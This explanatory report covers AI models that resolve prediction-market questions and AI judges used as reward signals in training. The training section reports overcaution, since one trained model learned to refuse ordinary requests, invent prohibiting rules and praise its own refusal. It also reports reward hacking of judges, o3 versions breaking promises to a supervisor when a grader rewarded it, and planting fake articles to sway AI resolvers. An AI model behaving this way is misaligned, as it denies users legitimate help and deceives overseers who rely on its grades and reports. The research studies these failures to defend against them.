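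A worker who called an answer acceptable in 2023 and one who called it bad in 2024 may both have been careful, because they were comparing it with different chatbots. Developers can reduce the effect of this shift in standards by asking which of two answers is better, or by having people regularly judge a few unchanged models as a reference. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to correct for the shift, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

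## AI models that resolve forecasting questions

Resolving forecasting questions by hand is slow. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions, which took an average of 13 minutes each even with some help from AI. At that pace, resolving the 162,000 markets that registered US exchanges listed each day in April 2026 would take more than 4,000 people working full-time, although many of those markets are near-copies that a single fact can settle. AI models are much cheaper. Kota puts the cost of the Optimistic Truth Bot, an experimental AI proposer built by UMA, at about half a cent per ruling.

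### How a model reaches a ruling

The model receives the question, its full rules and the relevant dates. The model, or the software around it, uses these to search the web and collects the results. The model then compares the evidence with the rules and answers Yes or No, usually with an explanation. Bosse and colleagues told their models to read the rules extremely literally, to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, and to point out the weakest step in that argument.

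Some systems let the model abstain. The Truth Bot can answer "too early", and Bosse and colleagues' system can annul a question. But Kota's models had to choose Yes or No, so they guessed when the evidence was missing.

A date limit keeps out evidence that the model shouldn't use. Suppose a contract asks whether a minister will resign by June 30, and the minister resigns on July 2. A search in August will mostly return articles about the resignation, and a model that overlooks the date may rule Yes. In an experiment, the limit also stops the model from finding reports of the ruling it is supposed to reproduce. Kota's software discarded pages published more than a day after the market's resolution date. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, only instructed their models to ignore later information, which is a weaker safeguard because a model may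 not follow the instruction.

Resolving a question is easier than forecasting it because a resolver only has to find out what happened, while even an excellent forecaster can't know how an uncertain event will turn out. Bosse and colleagues used the same questions for both tasks. Their best forecaster, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A resolver that is always certain and wrong on 5% of questions would score 0.05.

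A resolver with poor evidence can end up forecasting instead of resolving the question. One of Kota's questions asked whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. The index did pass that level, but the search returned only predictions from 2023 and 2024. All three models recognised that a prediction doesn't prove anything, yet they ruled No because they treated the lack of evidence as evidence that the index hadn't passed the threshold.

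Dates also caused trouble in an earlier test by the blockchain company Chainlink. In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) asked GPT-4o to resolve 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket, and it was right 89.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 99.7% on sports but only 84.3% on politics. It did poorly on questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about the cryptocurrency Dogecoin more than three times in March, because journalists rarely publish such counts.

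The Truth Bot also made errors by answering too early. UMA ran it alongside human proposers and published its answers on X without submitting them to the oracle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the bot's accuracy at 75%, compared with 98.2% for human proposers, and attributes many of its errors to answering before the deadline. Kota gives the bot's accuracy as 78% in one passage and about 90% in another, so the true figure is unclear.

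### Testing a resolver against an expert

Bosse and colleagues at the AI forecasting company FutureSearch used AI to write 14,073 questions in autumn 2025 on subjects such as sanctions, court cases and hurricanes, then filtered them down to 1,499. In January 2026, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent searched the web and ruled on each remaining question. One copy had different instructions from the other two. The copies disagreed on 131 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the tiebreaker.

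The expert forecaster independently resolved a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. The system had confused Yes and No on two questions, once in each direction, and had ruled on two others that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is slightly above 4% because they started by assuming that all error rates were equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one error and one correct ruling to the sample (5/102).

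This is good evidence of accuracy, because the expert checked the facts rather than another platform's ruling. But the questions were unusually suitable for AI. To pass the filter, a question needed the top rating for clarity, and an AI agent had to judge that another agent could "very certainly" resolve it. Most contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi have not gone through such a filter, so the error rate there could be higher.

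The agents did badly when the answer was in a database rather than in the news. One question was whether the US would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list by the end of the year. The Gemini agents got this wrong, apparently because they relied on news searches instead of searching the list itself. Agents also had difficulty with web forms, long PDF files and pages that load more content after a click.

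They also rarely annulled questions. The expert annulled three of the 100 because the required data wasn't available, and the system identified only one of those. Across all 1,499 questions, the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. This may be partly because the published version of the instructions asked for Yes or No and didn't include annulment as an option.

The choice of model also mattered. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any of that year's road-safety grants on its website during a particular period. Gemini 3 Pro resolved it using the current page, because the "last updated" date fell within the period. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either found archived copies of the page from the right dates or recognised that it couldn't verify the answer.

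### Testing models on disputed markets

Wen, Zhou and Huang chose much harder questions. They collected 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved, and asked five models with web access to rule on each one. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer was used as its ruling.

| Model | Agreed with UMA's ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
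| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA on 28 markets but changed its answer between runs on only 10, so it disagreed with UMA in all three runs on at least 18 markets. Either the model or UMA was wrong about each of those, and running the model again wouldn't show which.

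The high agreement may overstate the models' ability to resolve questions. Only an instruction kept them from using later information, so some may have found UMA's ruling and copied it. Wen, Zhou and Huang don't report how many of the 259 markets resolved No, so it is unclear how well a model that always answered No would have done.

In a second experiment, four of the models predicted whether a market would be disputed, given only its rules and dates. The test contained 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so random guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57%, DeepSeek V3.1 54%, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

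Wen, Zhou and Huang conclude that disputes depend mainly on later events rather than on how clearly the rules are written. This is plausible, since premature proposals cause many disputes and no model could predict them from the rules. But the result could also mean that these models were bad at identifying wording that would lead to disputes.

### What agreement with an authority proves

The model's 89.6% agreement rate with UMA equals its accuracy if UMA never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the model's accuracy also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as UMA.

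On a yes/no question, the model is right if it agrees with a correct ruling or disagrees with a wrong one. This gives:

model's accuracy = agreement rate + authority's error rate − 2 × (share of questions both get wrong)

Suppose UMA ruled correctly in 95% of the disputed markets. If the model disagreed with UMA every time UMA was wrong, the last term is zero, and the model's accuracy is 89.6% + 5% = 94.6%. If the model repeated all of UMA's mistakes, its accuracy is 94.6% − 10% = 84.6%. An agreement rate of 89.6% is therefore compatible with error rates from 5.4% to 15.4%, and even the lowest of these is slightly higher than UMA's 5%.

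If the errors were independent, the model's accuracy would be 94%, close to the top of the range. But UMA's voters and the model rely on the same news reports and ambiguous rules, so they probably share some mistakes. A model that copied UMA's published rulings would repeat every mistake in them.

The 95% is an assumption, and it may be too high for markets contentious enough to be disputed. The survey's figure of 98.2% for human proposers also covers undisputed markets. If UMA were right in only 80% of disputed markets, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 69.6% to 90.4%.

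An independent expert could narrow the range by reviewing the 27 markets on which DeepSeek V3.1 and UMA disagreed to see how often each was right. The expert would also need to check a sample of the 232 markets on which they agreed, because any shared mistakes would be there.

### Voting and debate between models

Kota tested whether several models could do better than one at matching Kalshi's rulings on the 1,189 questions. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results. All three received the same web sources for each question, up to 10.

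Individually, the three models were right on 81.2% to 82.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on 82.9%, and a vote that gave more weight to the more confident models was right on 83.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, majority voting would have reached about 91%. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

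Some of this correlation came from the shared evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the 10 sources mentioned it, and all three models ruled No. If each model had run its own search, one of them might have found an article reporting that he hosted.

Traders who stand to lose from such a mistake also have a reason to supply the missing evidence. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that rewards people for submitting evidence as well as predictions, and that can use the evidence to settle the question. Traders would then influence the outcome they were betting on, so someone would have to verify their evidence. According to the paper, peer prediction is unsuitable for this.

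Other shared errors came from how the models reasoned. One question was whether the first US budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. All three models found figures that added up to about $825 billion, but they ruled No because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

Kota also had the models debate. Each model answered alone, then read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer. The final majority was right 76.1% of the time, less often than any of the models working alone in the first experiment. Kota attributes this to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident but mistaken model leads the others to abandon correct answers.

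Kota's own figures don't support this explanation very well. After reading each other's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from correct to wrong and 43 from wrong to correct, for a net loss of two correct answers. Before the exchange, each model was right only about 75–76% of the time, so most of the drop must have another cause.

A difference in instructions is one possible explanation. Kota describes the debate's first round as identical to the earlier experiment, but the published prompts differ. The debate prompt included an instruction to rely "only on the evidence provided", which may have made the models less likely to infer that something had happened. The result is good evidence that the debate didn't help, but weak evidence that it did much harm. The OpenAI model did change 26 correct answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to correct ones, but that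 gap could be due to chance.

By December 2026, the models in all three studies were a year or more old. Newer models would probably misread fewer rules and confuse fewer dates. Wen, Zhou and Huang's results are consistent with this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with UMA about 10 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o. A better model still can't find a fact that nobody has published, and it may rely on a false page that looks authentic.

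### Sending uncertain cases to people

Although voting made the models only slightly more accurate, it helped to identify the questions they were likely to get wrong. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91:

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority right | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
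| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split, higher confidence | 46 | 56.5% | 20 |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.2% | 69 |

When the models split, the majority was only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. A platform could therefore escalate those questions to people. But that would catch only 89 of the 203 wrong rulings, because the models all gave the same wrong answer in the other 114.

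Confidence helps to find most of those. If the platform accepted only unanimous answers with higher confidence, it could settle 47% of the questions automatically, with 12 errors. People would resolve the other 626. If they were right 95% of the time, the combined system would be right about 96% of the time. At 13 minutes per question, they would need about 136 hours, compared with 258 hours for all 1,189.

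The 97.9% accuracy may not hold elsewhere. Kota set the confidence threshold and measured its accuracy on the same questions, many of which came from the same underlying markets. A different model might also report 91% confidence much more or less often. A platform would need to test the threshold on new questions and repeat the test whenever it changed models.

Results from Bosse and colleagues suggest that a second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different model or from one given different instructions. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the third agent on at least 100. All five of the system's annulments came from Opus 4.5, which saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If all three agents gave the same answer to a question that should have been annulled, Opus would not have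 seen it.

Kota suggests that disagreement among the models might also expose fabricated evidence. If a planted article led two models to the wrong answer but not the third, the split vote would send the case to a person. Kota didn't test this, and if the models share one set of search results, a convincing fake could mislead all three. They could then give the kind of confident, unanimous answer that the platform settles automatically. Running a separate search for each model and letting models abstain when there is little evidence would reduce this risk.

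### Choosing the AI judge before trading starts

In January 2026, the political economist Andrew Hall set out a more ambitious plan in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. A market's creator would choose a specific version of an AI model, write its exact prompt and specify its information sources. A blockchain would record these choices before trading began. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine the payout.

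The publisher, a16z crypto, has a financial interest in the idea. It is the crypto investment arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hall works with the firm's research lab. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), a16z crypto led funding rounds of $43 million and $16.7 million for Gensyn, which launched a platform for AI-settled markets in April 2026.

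Hall argues mainly that an AI model can't take a bribe. It has no bets on the market and holds no UMA tokens, so it lacks the conflicts of interest that journalists found among UMA's voters. Traders would also know the exact procedure in advance, and nobody could issue a new clarification halfway through, as Kalshi did twice in one day in the Khamenei market.

Hall concedes that the model would make mistakes, but argues that it only has to be predictable, because traders can price in its known weaknesses. Predictability may be enough for traders, but not for people who read the price as the probability of the event.

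Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A trader who lost could therefore rerun the model and get the opposite ruling. The chips that run the model perform thousands of calculations at once, and small differences in the order they finish can change the output. In Wen, Zhou and Huang's test, even the most consistent model changed its answer between runs on about 4% of disputed markets, although changes in its search results may also have contributed.

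Engineers can make a model's outputs repeatable. Bankless reports that a system called EigenAI produced identical outputs in all of 10,000 test runs by standardising the chips and the order of calculations. Repeatability lets outsiders check that nobody tampered with the run, but the answer can still be wrong, because a model that applies the rules wrongly will make the same mistake every time.

Gensyn's platform, Delphi, shows how hard it is to combine reproducible rulings with trustworthy evidence. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* says a market's creator can choose a commercial model that searches the web, but then nobody can reproduce the ruling exactly. The creator can instead choose a model that anyone can rerun with identical results, but must then look up the evidence and paste it into the prompt.

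Suppose a market is on whether the price of oil will exceed $120, and the true price is $107. If the market's creator enters $127, by mistake or on purpose, the model will resolve the market to Yes. Anyone who reruns the model will get the same answer and confirm the calculation. Gensyn acknowledges that its verification doesn't check the data.

The creator may also have a reason to cheat. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that creators provide a market's initial money and keep a position in it, so they can profit from a particular outcome. They also earn 1.5% of the trading volume once the market settles, whichever side wins. Other people can compare the creator's figure with the listed source, which discourages obvious lies. But a creator who can choose the model, write the prompt and supply the evidence can still influence the model's decision.

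A model that searches the web itself avoids this conflict but depends on pages that other people can change. If a model had resolved the Myrnohrad contract using the Institute for the Study of War's map, it would have found red shading at the intersection and probably resolved the contract Yes. Hall recommends using several different sources for this reason, and admits that planting a false story in a small outlet might be feasible.

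Announcing the model and prompt in advance also helps attackers. They can run the same model privately, show it many versions of a fake article and publish only the one that changes its ruling. Testing fake articles on UMA's voters is harder, because nobody can question them thousands of times in secret.

The danger grows if many markets use the same model. Hall wants platforms to settle on a few standard combinations of model and prompt, so that traders don't have to study a new judge for every market. But a trick that works on a standard judge could work on every contract that uses it, and even without manipulation, a misreading of a common phrase could affect hundreds of markets. Using several models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

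Under Hall's proposal, people would still decide which models to trust and what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. If those people can overrule the model in a particular market, traders once again have someone to bribe or threaten, but if they can only change the rules for future markets, the wrong payout stands.

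## AI judges used as a training signal

When a developer trains another model on an AI judge's grades, a single recurring mistake by the judge can change how that model answers from then on, whereas a wrong ruling on one prediction market makes some traders lose money.

Developers use AI judges in training because many tasks, such as writing a helpful essay, can't be checked automatically the way a sum can. People could grade the essays, but they are slow and expensive, and training can also teach a model to mislead them.

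### From grades to behaviour

Judges can grade in several ways. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked a judge whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct, and turned the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" into a reward between 0 and 1. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges score each answer from 0 to 9. They also tried judges that compare answers in pairs, which made training take about six times as long.

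Reinforcement learning then turns the grades into behaviour. Both studies used a method called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The judge grades each answer.
3. The software calculates each answer's advantage, which is its grade minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

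If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the others has about −0.35. If it accepts seven, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.35. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Whether an answer is true affects the model only through the judge's grade.

### Known biases

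*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) describes three biases of AI judges. A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it. Developers can detect position bias by swapping the two answers and asking again, since an unbiased judge would pick the same answer both times.

In training, such a bias rewards the model for producing whatever the judge favours. When Wang used a Llama model as the judge, the models being trained began to state their final answers in a phrase common in Llama's own writing. But length doesn't explain every failure. In one set of runs, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, and the others averaged 183.

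Judges can also be too lenient with work that looks tidy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software on a five-point scale and differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. It gave too much credit for clear names and comments, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the program ran. Over six rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions, the only reliable improvement came from fixing the order in which it had to write its output. The reference scores are also imperfect, because engineers scored only 15 of the 54 software directories and a model calibrated on their scores graded the rest.

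### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 380 of the 400 correct ones and 30 of the 600 wrong ones. About 7% of the accepted answers (30 of 410) are wrong, an error rate that seems low enough for training.

But the 5% is an average over the wrong answers that the model gives now. Suppose the judge accepts one rare kind of wrong answer 90% of the time, and that this kind makes up only one in a thousand of the model's wrong answers. A test on 1,000 answers would probably contain none of them. Training generates far more answers than that, and whenever this kind appears it will usually earn a reward. An ordinary attempt has a 41% chance of acceptance, so the model gains by switching:

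| Share of answers that use the exploit | Judge accepts | Actually right | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 66% | 20% | 71% |
| 90% | 85% | 4% | 96% |

The developer sees the reward more than double while accuracy falls by nine-tenths. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The judge's grades tracked accuracy at first, but training changed the answers while the judge stayed the same.

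If the model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, the judge accepts an honest attempt with probability 0.05 + 0.90*p*. The exploit earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only when *p* is below about 94%, and its advantage is greatest on the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly.

### Why this differs from bribery

When a model is trained against an AI judge, the judge applies the same standards throughout, and optimizing for reward finds the cases in which those standards fail. Someone who bribes a token holder or threatens a reporter, by contrast, is trying to change the answer an authority would have given.

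This can also happen without anyone intending it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four kinds of test environment without being told to. One of the experiments below uses 256 answers per step for 300 steps, which gives the model 76,800 chances to find a mistake.

Secret ballots, larger bonds, and rules against conflicts of interest therefore don't help. Hall argues that an AI model can't take a bribe. That may be a good reason to let one settle a market, but it offers no protection when the judge's grades train another model.

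### Stronger and weaker judges

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Most of the judges were larger models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The judges received each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. A program produced gold labels by comparing the solution's final number with the correct one. In the runs with AI judges, Wang used these labels only to measure the results.

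These are the results for the smaller model under seven judges. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | False acceptance rate at the start | False acceptance rate after 100–150 steps | Trained model's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
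| Llama, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 33% to 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% to 30% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 33% to 2% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |

Training made every judge much less reliable. Within each family, the larger judge was less affected, but size was a poor predictor across families. After training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89% of wrong answers, nearly twice the rate of the Qwen judge of the same size.

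The accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The largest Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

Wang also trained both models with the gold labels as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, whereas no judge had produced a clear improvement. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The short training run may therefore explain why the smaller model didn't improve under the best judge, but it can't explain why its accuracy collapsed to 2% under the weakest judge, because with gold labels it finished at about 32%.

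A developer who watched only the answers generated during training could have missed the problem. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of the smaller model's training answers rose at first from 24% to 39%. Most of this early rise came from the model giving its most likely answer more often, and its accuracy on new problems hardly changed when Wang always took that answer.

Wang's comparison of two model-judge pairs suggests that how quickly a model learns to fool its judge depends more on the judge's own ability than on its lead over the model. Researchers disagree about this, and one view is that the lead matters most, so a judge far stronger than the model should hold out longer. The judge was about six times the model's size in Wang's first pair and about five times in the second. The first pair failed after about 26 steps and the second after about 90, and the first pair's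 judge was the weaker of the two.

The evidence for this is limited. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge, with two to four runs of each, and couldn't separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it was about as good at the problems as that model. Wang cites a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model against a judge weaker than itself and found that weakening the judge further sped up the exploitation. Weaker judges matter most for the strongest models, since their developers may have no stronger judge to use.

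### Predicting the first exploit

AI judges can fail even when they are given the correct answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), judges compared the model's answer with a reference answer, yet some accepted replies with no mathematical content, such as a single punctuation mark or a bare assurance that the answer was correct.

A developer who finds several such flaws needs to know which one training will exploit. Lyu and colleagues proposed a simple measure called exposure:

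exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false acceptance rate for it

Suppose the model generates 256 answers per step. One pattern appears in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. Another appears in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about 1.2 times. The first pattern should spread first, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

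The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, seven judges and 14 known patterns. The patterns were so rare in the model's natural answers (19 in 174,760) that the researchers first added them to its training examples, at rates they chose separately for each pattern. A hidden program supplied gold labels by checking the model's answers. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false acceptance rate in only six.

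A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model in training would exploit it. One judge, trained specially by its developers to check maths, was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model they had built it from. But it accepted some of the empty replies far more often, and the model in training exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate judge failed in only one of three.

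All the exploitation happened on hard problems. This is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantages, by comparing each answer's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. An exploit that the judge accepts is often the only accepted answer to a hard problem, so it receives a large advantage, whereas on easy problems several correct answers are also accepted and its advantage is small. Developers who reserve AI judges for problems that the model rarely solves are therefore using them where exploitation is most likely.

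Measuring exposure takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers before each run, about 5% of the number the run would generate. But the method predicts only the first exploit. After one pattern becomes dominant, a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, as happened in several runs. The method also covers only patterns someone has thought to look for, and no list could include every plausible arithmetic mistake of the kind that fooled Wang's judges.

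### Judges that reason before grading

Both experiments mostly used judges that were small or answered immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning first is harder to exploit. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then used the smaller judges to train three other models and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

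Every trained model eventually earned nearly the top score from the judge that had trained it. The gold-standard judge often disagreed:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (100 is perfect) | Trained models' results under the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| The same, with a marking guide for each question | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
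| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Poor |
| 4 billion, trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8 billion, trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

Agreement scores before training would have been misleading here too, because the 4-billion-parameter judge had almost the lowest agreement but produced some of the best results.

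When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that prohibited them, and add a note praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold-standard judge gave these useless replies high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions specifically to prevent this.

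The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which is an OpenAI model like gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 compares answers on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The trained model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. A version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8%, even after a correction for style.

The experiment had a gold-standard judge but no human-checked gold labels. Without the manual inspection, it would have looked like a success for reasoning judges. The small judges had learned from the large judge's reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots, so high scores from the large judge were weak evidence that the answers were good. GPT-4.1 wasn't part of the training, so it must share some of these blind spots, but that may be because the same company developed both models.

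### Siding with the grader

The models in these experiments probably found their exploits by chance. A more capable model might instead work out what the grader rewards and act on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking. He distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which is earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. For example, a model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. The model behaves correctly on the test but may behave differently when no grader is present.

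Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. They avoided putting this in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test.

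The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
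|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed honesty earned the reward.

The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the documents said that the grader preferred a different programming style from the users or developers. Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader on average, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed relatively little. This is fairly good evidence that training had made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, not just to documents in general.

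*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, at least at the scale of Olmo 3. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because one person did the work during a course, on a different model with different training.

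### Which habits spread in training

Several recent papers borrow from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a formula that multiplies how common a behaviour is by how much better than average it scores:

change in a behaviour's weight = learning constant × share of answers that show it × its average advantage

This resembles exposure but adds a comparison with the model's other answers. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted a pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% rate for the model's answers in general, and the pattern never spread.

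A behaviour can also spread when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulation in which the reward depended only on an action's quality. A second trait became more common if high-quality actions tended to have it, and less common if they tended to lack it. So if a judge grades confident answers higher because they are more often correct, training could make the model more confident even where it is wrong.

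Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 3, 2026) develops a similar framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers can use the framework to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This may be because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, following the grader's preferences scores well across many kinds of task.

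In a training run of 10,000 updates spread evenly across 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 kinds of task, that falls to about 10. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can earn rewards in all 10,000 updates in either case. In the simplified model, sufficiently varied training can therefore make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

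But honestly trying to do what the developer wants also works on every kind of task. When the grades are right, it earns as much reward as reward-seeking does, so the hypothesis doesn't settle which strategy training will favor. Reward-seeking earns more when the judge makes mistakes. A developer who adds many new kinds of task with unreliable judges could therefore encourage reward-seeking through both the variety of tasks and the judges' mistakes.

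### Defences

The experiments support using the strongest judge available, but neither size nor a recent release date is enough to make a judge reliable. Lyu and colleagues audited two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted a particular empty reply on 84.7% of problems, while the other accepted each known pattern on at most 1.5%. A specialised judge with 0.5 billion parameters accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%, and no model learned to exploit it, but it wasn't tested on fluent wrong solutions like those in Wang's experiment.

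Adding a second judge helps if it has different weaknesses. In the earlier worked example, suppose each answer also needs approval from a second judge, which has the same error rates as the first on ordinary answers but makes its mistakes independently. Both judges would accept about 36% of ordinary attempts. If the second judge accepted the exploit 5% of the time, both would accept it only 4.5% of the time, and training would not favour it. But if the second judge accepted the exploit more than about 40% of the time, training would still favour it.

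The evidence on whether judges share weaknesses is mixed. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the larger ones had partial success. This test may overstate how much a second judge helps, because Wang didn't train a model against both judges at once. Such a model would be rewarded only for finding mistakes that both judges make, and the useless refusals that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 show that judges can share mistakes.

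Gold labels can reveal the problem even if they are too expensive to use as the reward. In the worked example, a developer who checked 100 accepted answers would expect to find about 7 wrong ones at the start and 71 once half of the model's answers used the exploit. Even a small sample would show the change, but the developer has to sample often. After about 19 training steps, Wang's weakest judges were accepting more than half of the wrong answers they had once rejected.

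Gold labels also have to be correct. Wahi ran a system in which one AI model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the changes that scored best. This is a different kind of training, but it similarly searches for high scores. One incorrect label led the system to delete correct rules on legal compliance to make its answers match it.

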